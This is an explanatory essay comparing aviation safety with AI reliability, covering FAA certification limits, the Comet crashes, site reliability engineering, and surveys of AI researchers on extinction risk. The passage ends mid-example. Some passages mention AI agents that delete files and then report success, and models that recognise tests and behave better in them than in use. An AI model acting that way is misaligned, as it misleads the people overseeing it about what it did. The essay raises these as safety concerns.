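# Plane-crash analogies in arguments about AI reliability: when aviation's lessons transfer to software and when they do not

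## How airliners are kept safe and how software services are run

People often compare artificial intelligence (AI) to aircraft when they argue about its reliability. Some say nobody would board a plane as risky as the AI systems now on sale. Others reply that early planes were dangerous too, and that engineers made them safe by fixing whatever each crash exposed. Some propose AI crash investigators, and some warn, based on decades of work with airline pilots, that people supervise automation badly.

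These arguments all compare airliners with AI systems, which are quite different. A manufacturer designs an airliner, a regulator approves the design, and airlines then fly it for decades. In late 2026, AI systems mostly reach users as software services, which are programs that run on the provider's computers, that people use over a network, and that the provider can change at any time. Engineers have good methods for keeping both airliners and software services reliable, but the methods differ, and whether a comparison holds can depend on the details.

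### Failure conditions and the one-in-a-billion target

Before an airliner design enters service, a regulator must certify that it meets the safety rules. For systems such as hydraulics, electrics and flight computers, much of the certification work consists of listing failure conditions. A failure condition is a state caused by one or more faults, such as the loss of all braking, together with its effect on the aircraft and the people in it. Engineers grade each condition by the harm it would do, and the more harmful it is, the rarer it must be. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets out five classes of severity.

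| Class | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly thinner safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly thinner margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much thinner margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
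| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure is the famous one, and its derivation is short. In the 1960s British regulators were writing the safety standard for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated, roughly, that a tenth of those accidents came from the aircraft's systems, which left the systems an allowance of one severe accident per ten million hours. Showing that all the catastrophic failure conditions of an aircraft together stayed within that allowance proved onerous. So the regulators assumed that there were no more than a hundred such conditions and gave each an equal share:

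10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The tenth is a rough estimate and the hundred is an assumption. One in a billion is the share of the total allowed risk assigned to a single failure condition, not the chance that a plane will crash.

The limit is also looser than it sounds. The world's commercial jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026). If each jet had a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, and each condition occurred at the maximum allowed rate, faults in aircraft systems would cause about eight catastrophes a year. The real number is much lower. Boeing counts 31 fatal accidents from all causes in the ten years to 2025. The FAA warns that the values are not goals or expectations for the accident rate. It has kept them because aircraft designed under them and the rest of the guidance have proved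 acceptably safe in service.

Under FAA guidance, designers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and must ensure that no such failure is catastrophic. A calculated probability below one in a billion does not exempt a design from this rule, nor does it satisfy the FAA if experience indicates that the failure can happen anyway. These calculations supplement engineering judgment, and the FAA may accept a result up to three times the limit as "on the order of" one in a billion.

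Engineers usually reach figures this small by multiplication. Suppose a hydraulic pump fails about once in 100,000 hours, and a second pump, which can do the whole job alone, fails equally often. The chance that both fail in the same hour is then about one in ten billion, if the failures are independent. Software errors do not fit this arithmetic well, because software does not wear out. For complex systems, the FAA also relies on checks of how the developer specified, built and tested them.

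### The other safeguards, and the record

Design rules only partly explain why airliners are safe. *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty* (McCormick, Graydon and colleagues) recounts that engineers in the first years of flying relied on durable parts for safety and learned that no part is durable enough. They then added redundancy, such as a second engine or hydraulic line that keeps the aircraft flying when the first one fails. Airlines train their crews extensively, including for emergencies that most pilots will never face. Flight recorders store control inputs, system states and cockpit sound so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. Independent bodies such as the US National Transportation Safety Board investigate accidents with the manufacturers' help and publish the causes. Anyone who works in aviation can also report a hazard anonymously and without punishment, and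 *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (Higgins) gives this practice much of the credit for catching problems before they become accidents.

In 2024, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT measured the risk of air travel as deaths per passenger boarding. According to MIT News' *Study*, an account of their paper, the worldwide risk in 1968–1977 was one death per 350,000 boardings. Over the next three decades it fell to one in 750,000, then one in 1.3 million, then one in 2.7 million. It reached one in 7.9 million in the decade to 2017 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk thus fell 39-fold in about fifty years, roughly halving every decade.

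This trend is a world average across countries with very different safety records. In 2018–2022, the risk per boarding was 36.5 times as high in the group of countries with the worst records as in the group with the best. The paper measures the improvement but does not establish its causes. Barnett plausibly suggests better technology (such as collision-avoidance systems), training, and the work of regulators and investigators, but nobody has determined how much each contributed. This evidence therefore does not support crediting the whole record to one safeguard.

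The latest annual figures are a little worse than the trend. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted 51 accidents among 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight of them were fatal, and 394 people aboard died. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) adds 35 deaths on the ground or in other aircraft. The crash of Air India flight 171 at Ahmedabad caused 241 of the deaths aboard and 19 of the others. Because one crash can dominate a year's total, safety analysts prefer averages over several years. Those averages show one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016. The United Nations aviation agency, ICAO, reports 85 accidents for 2025, with four fatal ones and 387 deaths. The two counts differ partly because ICAO covers only scheduled flights, while IATA also includes charter and cargo flights but leaves out events in which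 nobody died and the damage was cheap to repair. Anyone comparing an accident rate for AI with the rate for aircraft has to choose one of these definitions.

Many people died in accidents before airliners became this safe. Boeing counts 645 fatal accidents to commercial jets between 1959 and 2025, in which 30,434 people aboard and 1,282 others died. That total excludes Soviet-built and Chinese-built jets. It also excludes Air India 171, because the type of accident was still undetermined when Boeing published. Higgins puts the number of deaths in all civil aviation since 1903 at about 185,000.

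### How engineers run a software service

When a photo-sharing site goes down for ten minutes, its users are annoyed but nobody is hurt. The methods for running software services developed around failures of roughly this severity. Google's methods, which it calls site reliability engineering, are among the best documented. The company has described them in several books, most recently in a rewritten second edition of *Site Reliability Engineering*.

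The central idea is the service-level objective, a target for some measured property of the service. Google's *Service Level Objectives* gives the example of completing 99% of requests within 100 milliseconds. Another common measure is availability, the share of valid requests that succeed, which engineers count in "nines". Three nines, or 99.9%, means that one request in a thousand can fail. If the failures all came together, the service could be down for almost nine hours a year at three nines, or about five minutes at five nines.

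The permitted shortfall is called the error budget. While some of it remains, engineers can keep releasing new versions, which are useful but risky; when it runs out, they have a reason to hold back. Google's *Embracing Risk* argues that a target of 100% is a mistake because extreme reliability is expensive and slows down new features, and users would hardly notice it, since their phone networks fail more often than the service does. Google periodically took Chubby, an internal service that many of its other programs depend on, offline on purpose because it failed so rarely that the engineers who used it had started to assume it never would.

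The FAA classifies failures by harm, while an availability target counts every failed request equally, whether it was for a holiday photo or a hospital record. The target also counts only certain kinds of failure, so a service can achieve 99.999% availability while promptly returning wrong answers. Google's engineers write that every system should track correctness, meaning whether the answer was right, but that ensuring it is usually not the reliability engineers' job.

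In Google's experience, most incidents follow a change to a program or its settings, and Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, writes that the company's reliability engineers now assume that any new release may contain bugs. They therefore use staged releases, also called canarying, in which a few users get the new version first. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a new version with a defect that makes 20% of requests fail. If the engineers give it to everybody at once, 20% of all requests fail until somebody repairs it. If they send it only 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail, and the engineers can compare its error rate with that of the old version running beside it. When the new version is clearly worse, they roll it back, restoring the old version for everyone, and then look for the bug.

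Staged release works only if the trial is long and varied enough to expose the defect, and if the defect shows up in something the engineers measure. When it works, it makes changes easy. Google's guide discusses teams that release twenty times a day. An aircraft manufacturer that modifies a certified design must at least assess how the modification affects the original safety analysis, and a large modification may require a new plan for showing that the aircraft complies with the rules.

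After a serious outage, the engineers write a review of what went wrong and why. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes these reviews as "blameless". The writers look for contributing causes and assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on what they knew, because people who expect punishment hide problems. Google's engineers trace the idea to healthcare and avionics (aircraft electronics), so software has already adopted this lesson from aviation.

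### Language models and AI agents

Many of the AI systems in these arguments are language models, which are programs that continue a text. Developers train a language model on a huge amount of text, adjusting billions of numbers inside it until it predicts well which word, or piece of a word, comes next. They then train it further to give helpful answers. To respond to a request, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece, the software around it picks one, usually with some randomness, and the process repeats with that piece added to the text. If "yes" has a 60% probability of being the first word and "probably" has 30%, about three answers in ten will begin with "probably", and the rest of each answer will build on that word. This is the main reason the same request can produce different outputs. Providers can have the software always pick the most likely piece, but some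 variation may remain because the computers process many users' requests together, which can cause tiny rounding differences that change the choice between two almost equally likely pieces.

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model writes a command, such as one to search files or send a message. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model then writes the next command. This continues, with little human direction, until the task is done or the agent gives up. A different choice at one step can change the steps that follow, so two runs of the same task can produce different results.

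The results of a staged release are harder to interpret when the software is a language model. Google's engineers advise that a trial needs less traffic when the requests are more alike, and requests to a language model are extremely varied. A crash or a slow reply shows up at once in the error rate, but bad advice, or an agent that deletes the wrong file and then reports success, may not show up there at all.

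### A test for the analogies

A reader can check an argument that compares an AI system to aircraft by identifying the mechanism that made aircraft safe in the relevant respect, listing the conditions it depends on, and seeing whether the AI system meets them.

With redundancy, a second part does the work when the first one fails. The three-engined Junkers 52 and Ford Trimotor of the 1920s and '30s, for example, had a decent chance of surviving the loss of an engine. Redundancy depends on the parts failing independently, and in aircraft they have not always done so. McCormick and colleagues point out that contaminated fuel can stop every engine. They also describe an airliner on which a galley sink overflowed and ruined all four generator control units, because the installers had put them close together underneath it. Engineers call such failures common-cause failures.

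Suppose a company lets three copies of one language model vote on each answer, and defends the arrangement by pointing to aircraft with three engines. The copies contain identical learned numbers, so a question that misleads one will probably mislead the other two. The defence fails because it depends on the copies failing independently. If the models came from three different developers, this would be less clear, and somebody would have to measure how often they go wrong on the same questions.

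If a condition fails, the safety of aircraft is no evidence about the AI system, and whoever made the comparison needs a different argument. The system may still be safe, since software has protections that aircraft lack. For example, the provider of a service can often restore last week's version within minutes, which is impossible for an airliner in flight.

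## The argument that nobody would board a plane this risky

The best-known comparison between AI and aircraft starts from the claim that nobody would board a plane if half the engineers who built it thought it had a 10% chance of crashing. People who make this argument add that about half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something as bad, and conclude that AI companies should not go ahead at those odds.

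*You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, a New York Times essay by Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), opens with the comparison and made it famous. Harari is a historian, and Harris and Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the harms of technology. Raskin also asked the television presenter Lester Holt whether he would board such a plane, and Holt replied "Leave me at the gate!", according to a summary of *AI 'race to recklessness' could have dire consequences*.

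The argument came back in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety giving them such odds before takeoff. Later that month, The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) published a reader's letter titled *I don’t want a ticket on AI Airlines!*, and on 30 November the newsletter writer BrooklynDad_Defiant! (2026) used the headline *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?*

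Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. About half of the people who build AI put the chance that it will cause human extinction, or a similar catastrophe, at 10% or more.
2. Nobody should board a plane if half of the engineers who built it put the chance of a fatal crash at 10% or more.
3. Going ahead with AI is like boarding that plane, except that everybody is aboard.
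4. So developers should not go ahead while the odds are this bad.

Premise 2 holds even though the engineers disagree. Even if the other half were certain that the plane was safe, a passenger who trusted all the engineers equally would put the risk at 5% or more and would not board.

People who use the argument differ on what "not going ahead" means. Harari and colleagues wanted companies to deploy AI no faster than societies can safely absorb it. According to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, even a 5% chance of killing everyone is far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field.

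### The surveys behind the 10%

The figure comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022), run by the research group AI Impacts. The group contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at either of two machine-learning conferences in 2021. It received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%.

In the main question, AI Impacts asked researchers to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Of those who answered, 48% gave the extremely bad outcome at least 10%. The median was 5%, and a quarter gave it 0%. AI Impacts also asked smaller, randomly chosen groups more specific questions about extinction.

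A larger survey, in October 2023, questioned authors from six publication venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses, from 15% of the people reached, with medians close to those of the earlier survey.

| What researchers estimated | Median in 2022 (people answering) | Median in 2023 (people answering) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming machines surpass people at every task | 5% (559) | 5% (2,704) |
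| Future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% (149) | 5% (1,321) |
| Human inability to control AI causing the same | 10% (162) | 10% (661) |
| Future AI advances causing the same within 100 years | Not asked | 5% (655) |

The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. On the three extinction questions in 2023, the share who gave at least a 10% chance was between 41% and 51%, depending on the wording.

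The Times essay described the 2022 results loosely. It said that over 700 top academics and researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" took part, and that half of them gave extinction or severe disempowerment at least a 10% chance. Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* points out that this result comes from the question about control, which only 162 people answered. The respondents had all published at a conference, which doesn't mean that they had built AI for a leading company. A correct version of premise 1 would be that nearly half of the machine-learning researchers who replied gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. This is a bit weaker than the original premise, but the argument can still work with it.

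There is little newer evidence about researchers in general. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, ran another in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still lists its results as "coming soon". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll at Harvard in which the median answer fell in the 40–60% band. The people polled had chosen to attend an event on the subject, so the poll is not a substitute for a survey of the field.

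Individual insiders have given figures at least as high. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year misalignment (AI systems pursuing something other than what people intended) stops people from living normally, because they are dead, enslaved or suffering collateral damage. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) also reports that he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if development goes as fast as possible. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). These estimates are not all for the same event,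 since Hubinger's figure is for extinction, while Christiano's 20% includes outcomes that most people survive.

### Ten per cent and one in 13.7 million

Airlines had one death per 13.7 million boardings in 2018–2022, so a 10% risk is about 1.4 million times the risk of boarding an airliner. At that rate, someone who flew once a day would need about 4,000 years to reach a 10% chance of dying in a crash.

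This ratio somewhat overstates the contrast, because people fly repeatedly, whereas the researchers were estimating the chance of something that could happen only once, mostly with no time limit. A person who takes ten flights a year for sixty years faces a total risk of about 1 in 23,000. Ten per cent is about 2,300 times that, which is still far more than any airline passenger accepts.

The two numbers also differ in kind. The aviation figure is a measured frequency, which researchers calculated by dividing deaths by boardings. If planes crashed on 10% of flights, there would be more than 10,000 crashes a day at 2025 traffic levels, and researchers could measure the risk without surveying engineers. The AI figure is a judged probability, which expresses how strongly someone expects an event. Researchers can't check it by counting extinctions, and if humanity survives the century, that will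 not settle whether the risk was 1% or 30%.

Shendruk (2026) argues in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that this makes the numbers worthless, and that combining many of them only turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa objected to the Times essay itself on similar grounds, writing that flight safety rests on well-understood physics and data and the AI estimates do not. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, has put the risk at 10–20% and, in 2024, at above 50%, but even he says that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

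Some judged probabilities are still useful. Engineers also have to judge a new aircraft's risk before it has flown, but they start from measured failure rates and tests. AI Impacts' respondents gave a number without having to justify it. Their answers show that many informed people cannot rule out a catastrophe, but they do not measure how likely one is.

The argument may hold even if the researchers' 10% estimate is far too high. If they exaggerated a hundredfold, the true risk would be 1 in 1,000, which is still more than twenty times the risk from a lifetime of flying. A millionfold exaggeration would defeat the comparison, because the true risk would then be about that of a single flight. An error that large seems unlikely, but Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of AI risk nearly a million times apart, depending on how the experimenters asked.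 The low answers came from people who had first seen examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace replies that the result has appeared only once, and that somebody who means 0.0001% is unlikely to write 5%. Researchers who have thought more about AI's effects also tend to give slightly higher numbers. These are decent reasons to doubt that researchers are wrong by a factor of a million, but 10% is still an estimate rather than a measurement.

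An estimate of AI risk also differs from a crash rate because it is partly a forecast of how people will respond to the danger, whereas passengers' fear does not make a plane safer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but expected humanity to rally as the risk rises. Two people who agree completely about the technology could give very different numbers if only one of them expects governments to step in.

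### Who answered, and what they know

Sundin's most damaging charge is that the question about control had a response rate of 4%, with 162 answers from the 4,271 people contacted. This is misleading because AI Impacts showed the question only to a random subset of respondents, so the small number doesn't mean the rest skipped it. In the 2023 survey, people answered on average 96% of the ordinary questions they saw.

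A more serious problem is that 83% of those invited to the 2022 survey never replied. If none of them would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, the true share would be about 8%, not 48%. That is unlikely, because the 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and respondents who had given little thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median on extinction as everyone else. Worried researchers may well have replied more often, but that can't account for the median.

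Other critics object to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading it, partly because it asked people to assume that machines will surpass humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyzed the risks carefully. Grace replies that people had often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried, and that even rough guesses are enough to refute this.

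This answer successfully defends the survey, but not the comparison with engineers. An aircraft engineer knows a particular plane and can say which part is likely to fail. Sundin compares the survey to asking the Wright brothers about the risks of a jumbo jet. AI systems have since become much more capable and autonomous, so his comparison is less apt now, but the respondents were still forecasting machines that did not exist. Many also lacked the relevant expertise. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety.

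Hubinger is much closer to the engineer in the story. Besides estimating the risk, Hubinger said that Anthropic has no plan yet for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under human control. A passenger should care more about the lack of a plan than about the percentage, because the percentage is a forecast, while the head of that research is well placed to know whether a plan exists now.

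### Benefits and the cost of waiting

A passenger who refuses to board misses a holiday or a meeting, but refusing a risk can have much worse consequences. A patient with a fatal disease may reasonably accept an operation with a 10% risk of death, and people who expect AI to cure diseases see the choice about AI the same way. Amodei, who gives a 25% chance of a very bad outcome, also gives a 75% chance that things go "really, really well". In the 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

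Harari and colleagues accept that AI could help defeat cancer, but reply that a skyscraper of benefits is no use if its foundation collapses. This is a good reply if the benefits will still be available later, because the choice is then between going ahead now and going ahead later, more safely. Even then, people whom AI might have saved will die during the delay.

The disagreement depends on how much a delay would lower the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year, and about 8 billion are alive. As a rough calculation, suppose AI would have prevented all those deaths, and a year's delay lowered that risk by one percentage point. The delay would then lead to 60 million deaths and prevent 80 million on average. If it lowered the risk by only half a point, it would lead to more deaths than it prevented, counting only people now alive. Nobody knows how much a year's delay would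 lower the risk, and the answer depends on what developers did with the year.

Most of the researchers did not draw the boarding argument's conclusion from their own estimates. When Grace and colleagues asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. Anyone who cites the researchers as authorities on the danger has to explain why they should not also be trusted on what to do about it. One possible explanation is that knowing how a machine works does not give someone the right to accept its risks for everyone else.

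### Passengers who cannot refuse

People cannot opt out of the risks of AI the way a passenger can refuse to board a plane. Harari and colleagues made this part of their argument, describing AI companies as caught in a race "to put all of humanity on that plane". The lack of choice makes the comparison with a passenger less accurate, but it strengthens the moral complaint. A closer comparison is with people who live under a flight path, like the 19 who died on the ground when Air India 171 crashed. They did not choose to take the risk, and they depend on governments to ground unsafe aircraft.

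Requiring every person's consent would be too strict, because anyone could then veto a power station or an airport. People usually handle shared risks through public decisions, with rules that bind whoever creates the risk. The boarding argument supports making that kind of decision about AI, rather than leaving it to the companies alone.

A company might answer that stopping would achieve nothing because a rival would carry on. That may excuse a single company, but it is not an argument against a rule that binds them all. Harari and colleagues also considered the rivalry between the West and China, and argued that releasing uncontrolled AI could be the reason the West loses. They may be right if the danger is as great as they believe, but someone who doubts the danger has no reason to accept this. Aviation offers little help with the political question of whether rival governments could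 agree to stop.

### The argument without the number

The comparison raises the question of how much risk is tolerable, even though the 10% cannot serve as a crash rate and the ratio of 1.4 million does not measure how much more dangerous AI is than flying. Aviation regulators set risk limits before an aircraft enters service, and no plausible limit on the risk of everyone dying would be as high as 5%. AI developers who think the real figure is much lower can say what limit they accept and why they believe they meet it.

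The lack of data also counts against the critics. Shendruk is right that nobody has a record from which to calculate the risk of extinction. But an aircraft manufacturer with no evidence about a new design cannot assume it is safe. The manufacturer has to show that it is, and passengers are willing to board because somebody has checked. Harari and colleagues made the same point about medicines, which companies must test before selling.

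The burden of proof applies most naturally to systems that developers have yet to build. According to Axios's summary, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, so the boarding argument gives little reason to stop using a current chatbot and a better reason to ask for evidence before a company builds superintelligence. The developer would have to say what evidence could show that such a system is safe, and obtain it without first exposing everyone to the danger.

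## The argument that AI will become safe by repair, as aircraft did

Yann LeCun thinks it is too early to ask for such evidence, because nobody can make a machine safe before somebody has designed it. According to TechSpot, he told the BBC in 2023 that this was like asking someone in 1930, before anyone had invented the turbojet, how to make one safe. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* reproduces a fuller version, in which he said that engineers would make AI safe by "a process of iterative refinement", as they had with cars and planes. He added that getting it slightly wrong might hurt some people but would not wipe out humanity.

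LeCun also thinks that people who fear AI imagine developers behaving foolishly. In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, he compared their scenario to building the first transatlantic jet, putting a thousand people in it without a test flight, and hoping for the best. He said airliners became safe through "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering", most of it too technical for outsiders to follow. He still calls fears of extinction wrong, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he told a conference audience that email had brought spam and scams, and that people had fixed those too.

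The blogger Nicholas Decker made a more detailed version of the argument in *AI Alignment is the Default*, published in July 2026. He expects alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, to go like aviation safety, where there is "no grand theory of why airplanes crash". If metal fatigue in an engine brings down a plane, regulators require inspections for it, and engineers move on to the next problem. Decker points out that engineers also test in advance, build in redundancy and watch for deviations that could become dangerous. Nobody works on keeping flying saucers from crashing, he argues, but if somebody invents them, engineers will test and patch them in the same way. He expects the same of future AI. He notes that people who theorised about AI in the 2000s pictured a discrete block of code and did not foresee machine learning.

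LeCun's point about timing is much weaker than it was in 2023, because companies now sell AI agents that researchers can study. Decker criticized a plan called AI 2040, and a reader replied under his post that the plan would slow development only once very capable systems existed, so that researchers could work on them. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether repair will be enough once such systems exist.

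LeCun himself doubts that repair will be enough for language models. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses how developers train these models on experts' answers to common questions, and LeCun says the training always misses a long tail of questions. He wants a new design with safety objectives built in, which engineers would then refine. Decker, by contrast, expects repair to work on the kind of AI that companies are building now.

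### The de Havilland Comet

The Comet, built by the British company de Havilland, began carrying passengers in May 1952 as the world's first jet airliner. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time, so the air in its cabin pushed outwards on the metal skin about 50% harder than usual. This load came and went with every flight, and repeated loads can crack metal even when a single load of the same size would not harm it. Engineers call this fatigue.

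De Havilland's engineers knew they were going beyond previous experience. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), they tested the cabin at twice its normal pressure, although the rules required only one and a third times. Both the company and the regulator believed that a cabin that survived this test would not fail from fatigue in service. In 1953, as officials were drafting the first fatigue rules for cabins, the company pressurised the front section of a test cabin about 18,000 times before the skin failed at the corner of a window. The company expected a Comet to make only about 10,000 flights, so its engineers considered the margin ample.

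On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, and all 35 people aboard died. The airline, BOAC, suspended its Comet services while a committee drew up a list of possible causes. The committee thought fire the most likely, and engineers modified the aircraft to cover what the regulator's chairman called "every possibility that imagination has suggested". They did nothing about fatigue in the cabin, because the 18,000 test cycles seemed to have ruled it out. Nobody had found the cause when flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing all 21 people aboard, and the government withdrew the Comet's certificate.

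Arnold Hall, who directed the government's aircraft research centre at Farnborough, then had a whole cabin tested. Engineers submerged it in a tank, filled it with water and repeatedly pumped in more to imitate the pressure of successive flights. Water hardly compresses, so a failure would leave a tear that they could examine. With air, the cabin would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb. The test aircraft had already made 1,230 flights, and after the equivalent of another 1,830 its cabin tore open at the corner of a window. The total of 3,060 flights was about a sixth of what the earlier test had suggested. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 flights and the Naples aircraft 900.

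Further measurements showed that the stress at the window corners was much higher than de Havilland had believed. FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* explains that the company's own fatigue test did not reveal the danger because it used a cabin section that had already been through a strength test at twice the normal pressure. The strength test had changed the metal at the corners in a way that made it resist fatigue better, and no Comet in service had been through such a test. Salvage crews used underwater television to recover about 70% of the Elba aircraft, including the piece of roof where fatigue had started the break-up.

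The repair involved much more than the window. From 1956, British rules required manufacturers to run the fatigue test on a complete cabin not already used for strength tests. Airliners now have rounded windows, which spread the stress, and their structures must stay safe despite certain kinds of damage until the next inspection. The Comet returned to airline service after four years, as the Comet 4.

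Decker could fairly cite the Comet as support, since engineers found a particular problem and solved it without any general theory of crashes. But they had made many patches between the two crashes, none of which dealt with the cause, and 21 more people died. Testing in advance had also missed the problem, because the test cabin differed from the real ones in a way nobody had thought about. The repair succeeded once engineers could explain why the cabin had failed.

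### What repair depends on

Four things made it possible to learn from the Comet:

- People noticed the failure. An airliner that falls into the sea is hard to miss.
- Society survived it. The two crashes killed 56 people, and everybody else was still there to ground the fleet and investigate.
- Engineers could explain the failure from the evidence, which included the wreckage and an intact aircraft of the same design.
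- The fix stayed fixed, because aircraft changed slowly. Later jets still had pressurised metal cabins with windows, so the lesson applied to them too.

Even when all of this holds, people die while engineers learn. TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's interview saying that trial and error in aviation had killed thousands of passengers.

### Failures that nobody notices or can explain

Repair works very well for some AI failures. If a chatbot insults customers or an agent deletes a company's files, somebody complains, and the provider can send a fix to every user within hours.

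Other failures go unnoticed. Bad advice does not show up in a service's error rate, and a company may run agent-written code for years without finding a security hole in it. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that this makes safety harder to achieve in AI than in aviation. He writes that nobody can "just track a single outcome" such as a safe landing, because AI can go wrong in as many ways as people can use intelligence.

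Training can make failures harder to see. The same reader of Decker's post objected that when developers train a model to behave well, they cannot tell whether they have changed its goals or only taught it what behaviour they expect. The reader added that models already show signs of recognising when they are being tested. A model that behaves better in tests than in use resembles de Havilland's strengthened cabin section, because in both cases engineers test something different from what people will rely on.

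Decker would have AI systems monitor each other, which he thinks can work even if nobody understands how they work inside. Barak also puts detection ahead of prevention, partly because it lets developers learn from real use and catch new problems before they do large-scale damage. Monitoring will surely catch some failures that people miss, but a developer who counts only the failures the monitors report does not know how many the monitors miss.

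Explaining a failure is in some ways easier with an AI agent than with an aircraft. The provider can record every command the agent gives and rerun the same model on the same task a thousand times, for much less than the cost of the water tank used to test the Comet. It is much harder to explain why the model's billions of learned numbers produced a particular command. Barak does not think this matters much, because people control companies and ordinary software without fully understanding them, by checking that they meet their specifications. A developer can check that a retrained model no longer makes a particular mistake. But without an explanation, it is hard to know which other situations would trigger the same fault. The committee that patched the Comet after the Elba crash was in roughly the same position.

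### Models replaced within months

An airline may fly one design for decades, so a repair to that design stays useful. AI developers replace their leading models within months, and the new model has different learned parameters, so a correction that worked on the old model may not work on the new one.

The tests can carry over, however. If a model deletes the wrong file, its developer can test every later model on the same task. This is ordinary good practice in software, and it gives AI developers something like the 1956 rule. Such testing works less well when a new model can do things that no earlier model could, because nobody has yet seen a model fail at them. Barak compares the change from GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to human-level AI with going from bicycles to spaceships in a decade. Even in aviation, the lessons did not always hold. The FAA describes the Comet crashes as forerunners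 of fuselage-fatigue accidents years later.

Barak's larger worry is about institutions. He notes that deaths per passenger-kilometre took fifty years to fall about a hundredfold. In January 2025 he expected AI to reach roughly human level in two to four years. At aviation's pace, the risk would fall by 17% to 31% in that time.

That comparison is a bit unfair to software engineers, who can release a fix the same day they see a failure. But regulators, courts and customers' IT departments are slower. Barak gives the example of MD5, a method of making digital fingerprints of files. Researchers knew of weaknesses in it by 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used it in 2020. These groups will probably not adapt to AI much faster than that.

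Institutions may have more time than Barak expected. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI affects the world only as people build applications and industries adopt them, and that each stage can move only so fast. If so, institutions have time to react to harms that come from widespread use. This is less reassuring about a dangerous model inside the company that built it, which could do damage before any other industry adopted it.

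### When most of the danger is rare

Some AI safety researchers object that repair removes the common faults and leaves the rare ones, which may pose most of the danger. Suppose, for example, that an AI agent has one common fault that ruins one task in 1,000, and 10,000 rare faults that each ruin one task in 10 million. Together the rare faults also ruin one task in 1,000, so the agent fails twice in every 1,000 tasks. Its developer fixes each fault perfectly the first time it appears.

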